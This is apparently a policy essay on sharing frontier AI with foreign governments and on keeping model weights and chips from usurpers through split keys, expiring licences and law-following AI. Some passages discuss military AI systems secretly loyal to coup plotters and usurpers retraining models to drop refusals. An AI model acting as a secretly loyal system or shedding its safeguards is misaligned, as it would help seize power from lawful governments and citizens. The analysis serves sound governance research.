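The State Department started Pax Silica, a group of countries, in December 2025 to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals to data centres. Its early members included Japan, South Korea, Britain and Singapore. Qatar, the UAE and India joined in early 2026, so it now has members from all four V-Dem classes. Its members share an interest in depending less on China.

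### What each level of access gives a host

A partnership can give a government anything from chatbot accounts to the means to train its own frontier model. The risk depends on what the government could keep if the supplier withdrew.

Using a model over the internet gives a government the least control over it, because the weights stay on the company's computers and the company can look for misuse and close the account. But a government can still make demands of a company that wants to do business in its country. In early 2024, after Google's Gemini gave an unflattering answer about whether Modi was a fascist, India told large platforms to get permission before releasing unreliable models, then dropped the requirement two weeks later. In July 2025, a Turkish court blocked answers in which xAI's Grok had insulted Erdoğan. A government can also train its own model on the outputs of a better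 one, though companies try to detect this.

A government that hosts data centres could seize the chips, cut the electricity or order local staff to hand over customers' data. It could also let Chinese companies rent the computing power remotely. The November 2026 rule is meant to stop such rentals, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other embargoed countries. The limit equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 design. If a government seized the chips, the United States could refuse to send replacements, and the cluster would fall behind within a few years.

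Holding weights is far more dangerous, and hosting a model often involves it, because a data centre can't run a model without its weights. A model with a trillion one-byte parameters is a one-terabyte file, which fits on a portable drive and would take less than 15 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit connection. A government with a copy could run the model in secret and retrain it to stop refusing requests. Encryption and staff vetting make theft harder, but insiders can get round both. In 2015 a Twitter employee working for Saudi Arabia used the company's own systems to look up data on more than 6,000 users. A safer option is to run the best models elsewhere and serve the country over the internet, and chatbot users would barely notice the extra delay.

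Training capacity gives a government the most, because the government gets its own model and people who know how to build the next one. The UAE trained Falcon 180B, its largest early model, on up to 4,096 of Nvidia's older A100 chips. The 35,000 chips approved for G42 in 2025 have more than 50 times the raw computing power of those A100s. Whoever runs a cluster can watch for large training runs and limit them. That safeguard is lost if the government owns and runs the chips itself, as Emirati agencies are now allowed to do.

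For a country such as India or Turkey, access to AI models over the internet is therefore a fairly small risk, because a supplier can withdraw it after a crackdown. American-run data centres are a moderate risk if they don't hold the most capable models. Giving a country model weights or training capacity requires trusting every future government as well as the present one, and competitive authoritarian regimes change too unpredictably for that. Established democracies deserve more trust, but they can break down too.

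### Who buys surveillance AI?

The best evidence on what governments do with imported AI comes from *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by Beraja and colleagues, the economists who studied facial recognition and protest in China. The paper covers 1,636 deals in which companies exported AI to 136 countries. Chinese companies made 250 of these deals, including 201 for facial recognition. American companies made 215 deals, including 128 for facial recognition.

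Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than strong democracies to buy surveillance AI from China, especially in years of unrest at home. The purchases also tended to coincide with a decline in the quality of the buyer's political institutions. The economists found no similar tilt towards these governments in American AI exports or in China's exports of other advanced technologies.

This doesn't prove that the imports caused the decline, because a leader planning a crackdown may buy cameras and weaken the courts at the same time. But the timing suggests that many of these governments, which included in-between regimes, wanted the technology for political control.

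The finding about American exports offers some support for American partnerships. But the data end before the Gulf deals, and a buyer's purpose is easier to judge with facial recognition than with general-purpose chips. A seller can guess why a police force wants face-matching cameras during a wave of protests, whereas a buyer could use the same chips and models to manage a hospital's records or to read dissidents' messages.

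### Would partners otherwise turn to China?

Supporters mainly argue that if the United States refuses to sell to a country, it will buy from China instead. *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026) describes the Gulf sales as part of a wider "Compute Diplomacy". There is evidence that this approach can work. By early 2024 G42 had sold its stakes in Chinese companies and agreed to remove Chinese equipment, and Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in the company.

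The threat to buy Chinese chips was weak, though, at least in 2025. In June of that year, Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025, most of them for customers in China. Reuters had reported a month earlier that a preliminary deal would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. China couldn't have come close to matching that, so the United States was in a strong position to negotiate over chips and could have asked for more. A threat to use Chinese models would be more credible, because anyone can download the weights of good ones.

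### Does partnership bring oversight?

Partnership brings some oversight. The US government stations an export control officer in the UAE, and the 2025 approvals came with reporting requirements. But the published conditions mostly concern keeping chips out of China. The July 2026 rule even made it easier for approved Emirati buyers to get some goods that the United States restricts for "crime control", a category meant to keep police equipment from governments that abuse human rights.

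The UAE has used American expertise for repression before. Reuters revealed in 2019 that former American intelligence officers had worked on Project Raven, an Emirati operation that hacked the phones of dissidents, journalists and foreign officials. American prosecutors fined three of them in 2021. The licence-free chips can go to any Emirati government agency, and outsiders would struggle to find out how a security agency used them.

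A more hopeful argument is that close ties can make a regime more democratic. In their 2010 book *Competitive Authoritarianism*, Levitsky and Way followed 35 competitive authoritarian regimes from the early 1990s to 2008, by which time 15 had become democracies. Regimes with dense ties to the West through trade, travel, education and the media usually democratized. This is a good reason not to isolate Turkey or India, where opposition parties could benefit from such ties, but a poor argument for selling chips to the UAE, which bans political parties.

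### Who gains leverage?

Critics also worry that hosts will gain power over their suppliers. The economist Raymond Vernon described a version of this problem in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). He argued that a foreign company has more bargaining power than the host before it invests, but once it has built a mine or an oil field it can't move it, and the host can demand better terms. Saudi Arabia, for example, took over the oil company Aramco from its American owners between 1973 and 1980.

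AI data centres differ from oil fields because their chips go out of date quickly. The host keeps needing new ones, so the United States keeps some power over it for as long as nobody else can supply them. A copy of the model weights, or a skilled local workforce, would weaken that power permanently.

Hosts can also gain influence by investing in AI companies. In November 2026, according to Lee, Gulf funds were reportedly discussing a share of an OpenAI financing round worth $20 billion to $30 billion. Amodei, who ranks autocracies with large data centres among the actors most likely to misuse AI to seize power, has a conflict of interest. In a 2025 memo to staff that WIRED obtained, he warned against putting large AI clusters in the Gulf but said that Anthropic would seek investment there. The Emirati state fund MGX joined an Anthropic funding round the following February.

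MGX also used a digital currency issued by a Trump family company to make a $2 billion investment, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). The Commerce Department promised in its July rule to "favorably review" MGX's chip applications, and Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded that the commerce secretary testify about it. This doesn't prove that the investment influenced the rule, but Congress has good reason to ask whether it did, because a government that can enrich the leaders of a supplier country may not need to seize the technology.

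When G42's permission runs out in April 2027, the United States could make renewal depend on who runs the clusters, which models they hold and whether independent auditors can check how Emirati agencies use them. These conditions would be a better guide to the danger than the country's regime label, and they would be easier to impose before the campus is finished.

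## Can custody of frontier AI be arranged to survive a change of regime?

Conditions on who runs a data centre work only while the government in power honours them. A coup or an election, whether stolen or legitimate, can put someone else in charge of the same machines. A custody arrangement is a set of legal, organisational and technical rules on who can run, copy, change or delete a frontier model. Ideally, it would pass the model to a lawful successor and keep it from a usurper.

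### Who decides which successor is lawful?

Whoever makes this decision could mistakenly give frontier AI to a usurper, or withhold it from an elected government and so overrule the voters. Hungary's 2026 election would have been an easy case because Orbán conceded. If he had alleged fraud and judges he had appointed had agreed, a custodian would have had to choose between a court ruling and the vote count.

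A custodian of frontier AI needs to check more than who holds office. Yoon Suk Yeol was South Korea's rightful president when he sent soldiers to blockade parliament, so a custodian who checked only that would have obeyed him.

The Bank of England faced a version of this problem from 2019, when Nicolás Maduro and Juan Guaidó both claimed to be president of Venezuela and each side claimed about 31 tonnes of Venezuelan gold in the bank's vaults. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court ruled that British judges had to accept the British government's choice, Guaidó, even though Maduro ran the country. Further litigation kept the gold in the vaults. A country that relied on AI for air defence couldn't switch it off for several years while courts settled a dispute like this.

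### Nuclear weapons after the Soviet collapse

Four of the nine states that have built nuclear weapons have had political crises that affected their control of the weapons, according to the essay collection *Nuclear Weapons*. The largest was the break-up of the Soviet Union in 1991, which left about 29,000 weapons spread across Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. *Non-Proliferation and State Succession* (Budjeryn, 2022) explains that other countries recognised Russia as the legal successor, but most of the other former republics considered themselves successors too.

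The new states put the weapons under a joint command that formally answered to four heads of state, but Sokov argues in *Nuclear Weapons* that in practice it answered to none of them. Russian President Boris Yeltsin was supposed to consult the other three on a special conference line before using nuclear weapons, but they had no way to stop him. The joint commander even tried to become a voting member of a council of presidents and prime ministers.

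In May 1992 the staff of two warhead storage sites at air bases swore allegiance to Ukraine. This gave Ukraine physical control of some warheads, but it still lacked the codes to arm them. Russian missile experts thought Ukraine could gain operational control within nine months. Ukraine's military advised against trying, because the country would have needed a costly new industry to maintain the weapons.

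The United States made diplomatic recognition of Ukraine conditional on a promise to disarm. By 1996, Ukraine had returned all its nuclear warheads to Russia in exchange for economic aid and security assurances, according to the Arms Control Association's *Ukraine, Nuclear Weapons, and Security Assurances at a Glance* (2022). Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022, so a government asked to give up frontier AI for similar assurances would have good reason to hesitate.

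The codes gave time for negotiation, and Budjeryn thinks the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty helped by providing an accepted rule on who could legitimately have the weapons. No such treaty exists for frontier AI.

### South Africa's decision to destroy its weapons

South Africa's white minority government had built six nuclear weapons and part of a seventh. President F. W. de Klerk ordered their destruction on 26 February 1990, according to NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types*, about two weeks after he released Nelson Mandela from prison. Engineers finished the work by July 1991. De Klerk told the public about the programme in 1993, and international inspectors confirmed that it was gone.

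Babbage (2004) argues in *White Elephants* that F. W. de Klerk ended South Africa's nuclear weapons programme mainly to stop a future government led by the African National Congress (ANC) from inheriting the weapons. She points out that ending the programme saved little money, and that keeping the weapons would not have endangered the country because they were secret. But South African History Online notes that the surviving records don't confirm this motive and most of the people involved denied it. The end of the Cold War is a plausible alternative explanation.

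Whatever the motive, destroying the weapons was the most reliable way to keep them from a successor. A government elected by a small minority made an irreversible decision that denied them to South Africa's first government elected by adults of every race.

### Custodians during a coup

In April 1961 four French generals seized Algiers to stop President de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. A nuclear device was awaiting a test in the Algerian desert. De Gaulle ordered the test to go ahead early, while the rebel leader, General Maurice Challe, asked the test commander, General Jean Thiry, to keep the bomb because it would "always be useful". The regional commander, who was responsible for defending the test site, had also joined the rebels. Thiry hesitated for about a day, then detonated the device on 25 April, a few hours after the coup had collapsed.

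Tertrais concludes in *Nuclear Weapons* that the device was never really at risk, because the rebels had few troops to spare and couldn't easily have turned a test device into a usable weapon. He thinks de Gaulle mainly wanted to show who was in charge. Still, for a day custody of the device depended partly on one general's loyalty.

During Turkey's failed coup of July 2016, the United States was storing about 50 nuclear bombs at Incirlik air base, according to unofficial reports cited in *U.S. Nuclear Weapons in Turkey* (Woolf, 2016). A tanker from the base refuelled the jets that bombed the Turkish parliament. The base's Turkish commander asked the Americans for asylum, but they refused, and Turkish authorities later arrested him, according to *Interviews Reveal Chaos at Incirlik on Night of Coup Attempt in Turkey* (2016). The government then cut the base's power for nearly a week.

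Roth's *Nuclear Security in Turkey* describes how American forces guarded American nuclear bombs there in underground vaults. The bombs also have coded locks, and nobody is known to have tried to take them. An American-run data centre abroad would be similarly protected against a quick theft, but a week without outside power would shut it down once its generators ran out of fuel.

### Afghan biometric databases

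The fall of Kabul in August 2021 is a closer precedent for AI, because the Taliban inherited information as well as equipment. Human Rights Watch's *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans* reports that the Taliban took control of identity and payroll systems that foreign donors had helped build. The systems held iris scans, fingerprints, home addresses and the names of relatives. The Taliban also seized American handheld devices for identifying people, according to the National Security Archive (2021).

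It is unclear how much of this data the Taliban could use. One former military commander told Human Rights Watch that the Taliban had taken his fingerprints to check whether he had been a soldier and said they would kill him if he had. They found no match. Biometric Update's *Evidence of Taliban attempting biometric searches leaves data access unclear* notes that this might mean they couldn't access the full records. In any case, the donors had no reliable way to delete the systems once the government fell.

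### How AI differs from warheads

Inspectors can count warheads and weigh the uranium from dismantled ones because each warhead can be in only one place. Model weights can be copied, so a government could delete a model in front of inspectors and keep a copy on a drive, leaving no evidence of it in the data centre. A custody arrangement for AI therefore has to work from the day the model is trained, since a single unrecorded copy can defeat it permanently.

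The bombs at Incirlik could sit untouched in their vaults for years, but a working model constantly needs chips, staff and electricity, which leaves it more exposed to the government of the country where it runs.

Time helps the custodian more with AI, because stolen weights might match the frontier for only a few months, and a usurper would then need chips and researchers to keep up. Protecting the ability to train the next model is therefore more important than protecting any one model's weights. But even an outdated model could help a government repress its own citizens, as the fairly crude system in Xinjiang did.

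### Split keys

One proposal is to encrypt a model's weights and divide the key among several people. In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a geometric method for dividing a key. Three points determine a parabola. Suppose the key is the height at which a secret parabola crosses the vertical axis, and each of five holders knows one other point on the curve. Any three of them can reconstruct the curve and find the key. Two of them learn nothing about the key, because infinitely many parabolas pass through their two points.

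Suppose a usurper has a 0.2 chance of capturing each of the five holders, by bribery, threats or replacement, and that each capture is independent. He gets the key if he captures at least three:

Chance of losing control = 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

Splitting a key among five holders, any three of whom can use it together, cuts the risk of losing control by about 70 percent compared with a single holder who has a 0.2 chance of losing it. This assumes that each of the five also has a 0.2 chance of being captured, independently of the others. If one government can coerce three or more of the holders and has a 0.2 chance of falling to a usurper, the chance of losing control goes back up to 0.2. If it can coerce only two and the other three are independent, the chance is about 0.10.

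The Soviet Union had three portable units for authorising a nuclear launch. According to *Nuclear Weapons*, the plotters of the August 1991 coup attempt had all three at some point. The heads of the three strategic services then cut them off from the command system.

A higher threshold makes both theft and lawful use harder. The table assumes that each holder misses or refuses one lawful request in ten, independently of the others.

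| Holders needed, out of 5 | Chance a usurper gains control | Chance a lawful request fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | Less than 0.01% |
| 2 | 26% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.7% | 8% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 41% |

A threshold of three looks like a good compromise in normal times, but holders are more likely to refuse when they disagree about who won an election, which is when the arrangement matters most. If each holder had a 40 percent chance of refusing the rightful winner, the winner would fail to get three to cooperate 32 percent of the time.

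Split keys also protect a stored model much better than a running one. To use the model, the holders have to unlock it, and whoever controls the computers may then be able to copy the weights. Some chips make copying harder by keeping data encrypted except inside the processor. But in 2025, university researchers extracted secrets from several current secure processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000. They needed physical access to the machines, which a government that had seized a data centre would have.

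### Approval by several branches, and sharing with allies

Forethought recommends that no single person be able to command enough military AI for a coup. Orders could pass through several officials in the normal hierarchy or need approval from several senior ones, and judges could be given a veto. These checks would help obstruct a sudden coup but would do less against an elected leader who already controlled the legislature and had appointed many of the judges.

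Holders can also outlast the government that appointed them. If Poland's constitutional court had held a veto over the state's AI after the 2023 election, the old ruling party's appointees could have blocked the lawful new government from using it.

Military officials would also object to the delay. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, partly because an enemy missile could arrive in about half an hour. Officials could make a similar argument about AI for missile defence or cyberattacks. The argument is weaker for AI that monitors citizens, since a government can almost always wait a few hours before searching millions of people's records.

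Allies would be good key holders because they are harder for one government to coerce. Giving each ally a full copy of the weights would be much riskier, because a usurper in any of the countries could run the model without the others. Spreading the chips among allies is safer, but running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, so a usurper with a fifth of the alliance's chips might be unable to train the next model and still have plenty to run the current one.

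### Licences that expire

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, describes another option. Manufacturers could build chips that stop working, or slow down, unless they regularly receive a new digital licence. If a host government fell to a coup, the issuer could refuse to renew the licence. With a 30-day licence, the usurper would have full use of the chips for at most 30 days.

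This would suit American chips in the Gulf quite well, because the host couldn't control the issuer. It would be a much weaker check on the United States. An American president who took control of the licensing office could keep his own chips running and threaten to switch off everyone else's. Allies would therefore want a say in issuing licences, which would bring back the problem of split keys. A usurper with enough time might also disable the licence check, and he could use any older chips without one.

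Buyers also dislike the idea of kill switches in chips. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips had none and shouldn't have them, because hackers or hostile governments could exploit them. That risk is real, especially if hospitals and power grids come to depend on the same chips.

Sunset clauses apply the same principle through law. A government's authority to use a frontier model might end after each election unless the new legislature voted to renew it. A usurper would then have to win a vote to keep that authority, and could not keep it just by blocking one. But expiry dates have done little to limit the Defense Production Act or Section 702 surveillance. A usurper who had already defied an election result would probably ignore an expiry date too, unless the chips enforced it.

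### Joint international projects

Several governments could build and govern frontier AI together, so that a change of regime in one country would leave the others in charge. They would need rules for suspending a member, and they would have to agree on where to put the data centres.

The wartime partnership on the atomic bomb is a discouraging precedent. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, the United States and Britain promised not to use the bomb against anyone else without each other's consent. The agreement was secret, and in 1946 Congress passed a law that cut Britain off from American nuclear information. In 1948 Britain gave up its veto. The United States had the factories and the weapons, so Britain had little power to enforce the agreement.

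A uranium enrichment plant in France is a better test of whether custody can survive a change of regime. The shah's government bought an indirect stake of about 10 percent in Eurodif, the company that owned the plant, and lent $1 billion towards construction. Iran kept the stake after the 1979 revolution but received no enriched uranium, and France eventually repaid the loan. Because the plant was in France, the arrangement kept the uranium from a government that France distrusted. It would have offered no protection if the revolution had happened in France.

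A joint AI project would be safest if no member could run the model alone. For example, one country could host the chips while others held most of the keys. But the host could still seize the machines while the model was running. The United States also has little reason to give other countries a veto over technology its own companies built.

### Models that refuse unlawful orders

The arrangements described so far try to control who can use a model. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, instead propose that companies design AI agents to obey the law and refuse illegal actions, even when these would benefit the person giving the orders. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), which evaluates the proposal, explains that the idea draws on the law of agency, under which an employee who breaks the law for an employer remains accountable.

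In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (2025), O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan argue that before the government entrusts AI agents with its powers, it should verify that they will follow the law even when told not to. Current law may not require this. Tom Davidson, who worked on Forethought's coup research, told Filan in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* that it might be completely legal to program military robots simply to obey the head of state.

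Law-following AI could restore some of the protection that reluctant soldiers gave South Korea in 2024. No custodian would have to decide who should have the model, because the AI could refuse an illegal order from anyone. But the AI would still have to work out what the law was, and Forethought admits that nobody knows how it should do this when parties make contradictory claims. After a disputed election, two people claiming the presidency might each give it a court ruling, and the people running its computers could show it a forged one. Courts could sign their rulings digitally to prevent forgery, but a usurper might capture the judge who held the signing key.

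Many abuses of power are legal. Hindenburg used his constitutional powers to suspend civil liberties in 1933, so an AI police system that followed the law would probably have enforced his decree. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that legislators wrote existing laws for people, and that some actions that are harmless when a person takes them become harmful at an AI's speed and scale. Concepts such as criminal intent also don't transfer easily to machines.

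AI systems that only refuse to help with a coup may not stop it. Davidson thinks one could succeed if 10 percent of military AI systems were secretly loyal to the plotters and the other 90 percent did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Training the rest to fight back would be even more dangerous, because they might misread the law and attack a legitimate government.

A usurper with the weights could retrain the model to obey him, so this safeguard still depends on the keys and access controls it was meant to make less important. It would work best against a leader who needs a coup to succeed within days and has no time to retrain thousands of systems.

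### What exists in December 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish specifications, documents that describe how their models should behave. In its January 2026 specification, Anthropic instructs Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. But Anthropic limits the document to its general-access models and says that some specialised models don't fully fit it. The company can also rewrite it, and training doesn't guarantee that a model will comply. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes law-following AI only as "plausibly desirable".

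No government has announced a custody arrangement designed to keep frontier AI from a domestic usurper. Existing measures are partial, and most serve other purposes.

| Arrangement | In use | Still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Split control | Approval by two people for access to weights, at Anthropic | Keys divided among branches of government or allies |
| Expiry | Export permissions with end dates, such as G42's | Chips that stop without a new licence |
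| Sharing with allies | A supply chain spread over several countries; early access for British testers | Joint control of a frontier model |
| International project | Cooperation on supply chains through Pax Silica | A jointly governed developer of frontier AI |
| Refusal of unlawful orders | Companies' own specifications and training | A legal duty for government AI, with independent checks |

The measures in use mostly protect against thieves, foreign buyers and ordinary misuse. A president who took over an AI company could order its staff to approve access and change the specification.

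Any stronger arrangement needs the consent of the government it would limit. Babbage draws on the political scientist Andrew Moravcsik, who found that governments are most willing to limit their successors when they don't know who those successors will be. The United States may be in that position from January 2027, when a Republican president will face a Democratic Congress and neither party will know who wins in 2028. To limit a future president from the other party, each party would have to accept limits on its own.

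## Should AI governance be built on regime type?

Most proposals for sharing frontier AI assume that a country's system of government should determine whether it gets the technology. A limit that both American parties accepted, by contrast, would bind any president, however democratic the United States was by then. Five possible designs differ widely in how much they rely on regime type.

### Five designs

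The simplest way to base AI governance on regime type is a fixed list of trusted democracies. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule came close, with its top tier of 18 allies. A list is easy to apply, but it assumes that the countries on it will stay democratic. South Korea was included six weeks after its president had sent soldiers to blockade parliament. Democracy Without Borders names ten countries where V-Dem newly counted democracy as declining in 2025. They include Italy and the United Kingdom, which are both on the list, and the United States, which wrote it. None of these countries has become an autocracy, so the list hasn't failed yet. The main objection is that a government that keeps such a list is very unlikely to remove itself.

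Access could instead depend on how each country is governed now. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes a coalition that starts with democracies and admits other countries willing to meet its standards. Members would share chips, deny them to adversaries, and reject AI-powered repression. The coalition would benefit his company by holding back the company's Chinese competitors. The design assumes that other members will notice a government's decline before it does serious harm, and that they will act. Amodei doesn't explain how they would expel a country that broke the rules, and he wants each member to keep full authority over its own affairs.

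A third approach is to put the same limits on every holder, such as a ban on mass surveillance of citizens whoever is in power. Amodei supports part of this too, and worries that AI will soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* describes leaders who go further, believing that only cooperation between the AI powers can make the technology serve humanity. Equal limits don't require regimes to be stable, but they do require inspection, and closed governments find it easier to cheat. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly ran a huge weapons programme for almost 20 years. Regime type therefore still matters for enforcement, even under equal rules.

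Some people prefer several holders that balance one another. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rival states would sabotage any AI project that threatened to make one of them dominant, and that the risk of sabotage could deter such projects. This approach can work even with some bad governments, as long as the others can see what they are doing and stop them. But each extra holder is another government that might break down. A balance between states also does little to protect people from their own government. For example, the United States has better models than China, but that does not make Uyghurs safer from the Chinese government.

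The last design would bar everyone from building AI beyond a set level of capability. AI companies ignored a 2023 open letter that called for a six-month halt on systems more powerful than GPT-4 (*China won’t win the AI race but would it be much worse*, 2026). In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a broader appeal to prohibit superintelligence until most scientists agree that it can be built safely and the public supports it. With a capability limit, nobody would have to trust a government with the most dangerous systems. But governments would have to agree on how to measure capability, and a country that cheated in secret would gain more if everyone else had stopped.

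### Decisions that can and can't be reversed

How well regime type guides a decision depends on how long the recipient has to stay trustworthy. A healthy Western democracy has a roughly 10 percent risk of breakdown over 20 years. If the yearly risk is constant, the risk is 0.5 percent over one year and 41 percent over a century. The periods in the table are illustrative.

| Decision | Can the supplier reverse it? | Period of trust needed | Risk of breakdown in that period |
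|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a model over the internet | Yes, within hours | 1 year, until the next review | 0.5% |
| Chip exports | Future sales only | 5 years, until the chips are outdated | 2.6% |
| Transfer of model weights | No | 10 years, if the model stays useful for repression | 5% |
| Permanent legal authority over frontier AI | Only if the holder allows it | A century or more | At least 41% |

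A government can revise a rule on chip exports every year. It would also usually have time to react if another country became autocratic, since Hungary and Serbia each took about eight years to go from liberal democracy to autocracy. Most of the policies Anthropic recommends can be revised in the same way, so regime type is a reasonable starting point for them.

Nobody can recall model weights after a transfer, so the recipient's regime type at the time of the decision offers little protection if an autocrat later inherits them. Publishing the weights is more drastic because it gives the model to every government at once, and Anthropic points out that users can then remove the model's safeguards.

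A permanent grant of authority is the worst case. If Congress gave the president lasting control of frontier AI because the United States was a democracy, the grant would remain in force even after democracy ended, and a president who wanted to keep it could use the AI to defeat attempts at repeal. The 41 percent figure is also for a healthy democracy, not one already in decline, and it doesn't account for the possibility that AI itself makes breakdown more likely.

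### What could replace the label?

Anthropic prefers democracies because governments that answer to their people face checks on how they use powerful technology. So a rule could test for those checks directly instead of regime type. Published research supports some of these checks much better than others.

| Possible test | Evidence that it helps prevent breakdown |
|---|---|
| Independent courts, and a leader who obeys them | Associated with less risk of decline and of breakdown |
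| Legislative limits on the executive | No clear link with either |
| Press freedom | Leaders often attack it first, so its loss is an early warning |
| Civilian control of the armed forces | Indirect: coups are associated with more decline and breakdown |
| Independent access for AI evaluators | No direct evidence |

The result for courts comes from *How democracies prevail*, which measured judicial independence and whether the executive respected court rulings and the constitution. A record of obeying courts is therefore part of the best-supported test. Strong courts made only a small difference to whether decline began, but a clearer difference to whether it ended in breakdown. The second finding rests on only 352 country-years of decline. A leader who plans to end democracy may also begin by defying judges, so defiance could be a symptom of that plan rather than a cause of breakdown,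 though it would still be a useful warning.

Legislatures can still be useful for governing AI despite their weak result. Congress could cut off funding for an abusive AI programme or demand its records, even if it couldn't save democracy as a whole. South Korea's parliament stopped martial law in a few hours, and yearly data on gradual decline can easily miss the value of such an intervention.

Press freedom is hard to test, partly because most democracy scores already include it. V-Dem's *U-turns* suggests another candidate, an independent election authority. Protecting fair elections, especially through such authorities, helped bring about almost half of the reversals of democratic decline between 2000 and 2023.

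A test based on evaluators' access has the advantage of concerning AI directly. A democracy could fail it by keeping its military models secret from everyone outside the executive, and an autocracy could pass part of it by admitting foreign inspectors. Tests of specific safeguards would also produce some uncomfortable results. For example, Singapore could pass a test based on courts even though its voters have never removed the ruling party.

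### Problems with using scores as triggers

Any rule based on current scores will lag behind events. V-Dem scores describe the situation on 31 December, and the report on 2025 came out on 17 March 2026, according to Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026). If a leader began to dismantle the courts in January 2026, the published scores wouldn't reflect it until about March 2027. AI companies would probably have replaced their best models several times by then.

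The scores are uncertain as well. V-Dem puts the United States at 0.57 on the Liberal Democracy Index, with a 68 percent chance that the true value is between 0.51 and 0.62. A rule that excluded countries scoring below 0.60 would exclude the United States, but if the errors follow a bell curve, there is about a 30 percent chance that its true score is above 0.60.

A rule triggered by sudden falls in a country's democracy score might work better. Only 36 of V-Dem's 25,464 yearly observations since 1789 show a larger one-year drop than the American one in 2025. But a leader who moved slowly, as Orbán did, could avoid triggering such a rule.

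Governments could also argue about which index to use. Freedom House gave the United States its lowest score ever for 2025 but still rated it Free. One of its researchers described free countries as "relatively stable" in L'Orient Today's *US earns its lowest ever score on freedom index*. An American official who wanted to avoid a cut-off would favour Freedom House's index.

If a score decided who got frontier AI, governments would have strong reasons to manipulate it. The World Bank abandoned its *Doing Business* rankings in 2021 after investigators found that staff had improperly changed data for countries including China and Saudi Arabia. Some governments attack the people who produce the scores. After V-Dem and Freedom House downgraded India in 2021, its foreign minister dismissed such critics as "self-appointed custodians of the world". Many of V-Dem's experts live in the countries they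 rate, so an angry government could also retaliate against them directly.

### Do existing bodies enforce democratic conditions?

The European Union (EU) has been fairly strict about who can join. It kept Spain out until after Franco's dictatorship, and Turkey's membership talks have been stalled since 2018. It has been much weaker with existing members. The EU can suspend a member's voting rights, but all the other governments must first agree that the country has seriously and persistently broken the EU's values. It opened this procedure against Poland in 2017 and Hungary in 2018. Each promised to veto action against the other, and neither lost its vote.

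Withholding money worked better, partly because it doesn't require unanimity. In December 2022 EU governments suspended €6.3 billion intended for Hungary. The EU also held back funds from Poland, and in early 2024 it cleared the way for up to €137 billion after a new government promised to restore judicial independence. But that government had come to power through an election, which may have mattered more than the money.

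NATO is a worse precedent. Its 1949 founding treaty refers to democracy and the rule of law, yet Portugal joined that year as a dictatorship. Greece stayed a member under military rule from 1967 to 1974, as did Turkey through several coups. The treaty has no procedure for suspending or expelling a member. NATO's members wanted allies against the Soviet Union, as the United States now wants partners against China.

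The Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC), an American aid agency, comes closest to a rule based on indicators. It gives large grants to poorer countries that do well on a scorecard. According to MCC's *Selection Criteria and Methodology Report for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), a country must pass at least 11 of 22 indicators, including one for personal freedom. It must also pass either the indicator for corruption or the one for government accountability. The board can also use its own judgement, partly because the data lag behind events.

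MCC has often enforced its standards. The Center for Global Development's *A Quick Look at MCC's New Scorecards* reports that the vast majority of countries chosen for its main grants passed the scorecard. MCC's *The Country Selection Process* lists a significant policy reversal as a ground for suspension or termination, and the agency ended its grants to Madagascar and Mali after coups. In 2015 the board postponed a decision on Tanzania over concerns about its government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Millennium Challenge Corporation* (2016). The board suspended the partnership a few months later, after the authorities annulled and reran an election in Zanzibar. The Congressional Research Service reports that it also deferred a decision on the Philippines, an American treaty ally.

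But the United States can change the test at any time. Until 2025, every country had to pass the corruption indicator. *Millennium Challenge Corporation changes country selection criteria* (Saldinger, 2025) reported that the new scorecard loosened that requirement. The board now also considers "America First priorities". President Trump made Azerbaijan, which Freedom House rates Not Free, a candidate for grants by waiving a separate legal ban on aid to the country.

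American law also restricts aid after a military coup. Mali, Niger and Burkina Faso, where soldiers seized power, are on MCC's list of 17 barred countries, but Egypt isn't. When Egypt's army removed an elected president in 2013, the Obama administration decided it didn't have to say whether this was a coup. Egypt was receiving about $1.3 billion a year in American military aid and was an important partner.

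These cases suggest that governments enforce democratic conditions best against applicants and weak countries, and when they only have to withhold a benefit. A coalition that shared frontier AI should therefore make each member's access expire unless the others vote to renew it. A member that became less democratic then couldn't keep its access by blocking a decision. This rule would still be hard to enforce against the country that makes the chips.

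### Could the United States cease to qualify?

V-Dem no longer classifies the United States as a liberal democracy, and Levitsky, Way and Ziblatt consider it competitive authoritarian. Some critics have argued since early 2025 that anyone who builds AI for the United States is helping an increasingly authoritarian country, and that the case for a democratic lead in AI therefore no longer applies to it.

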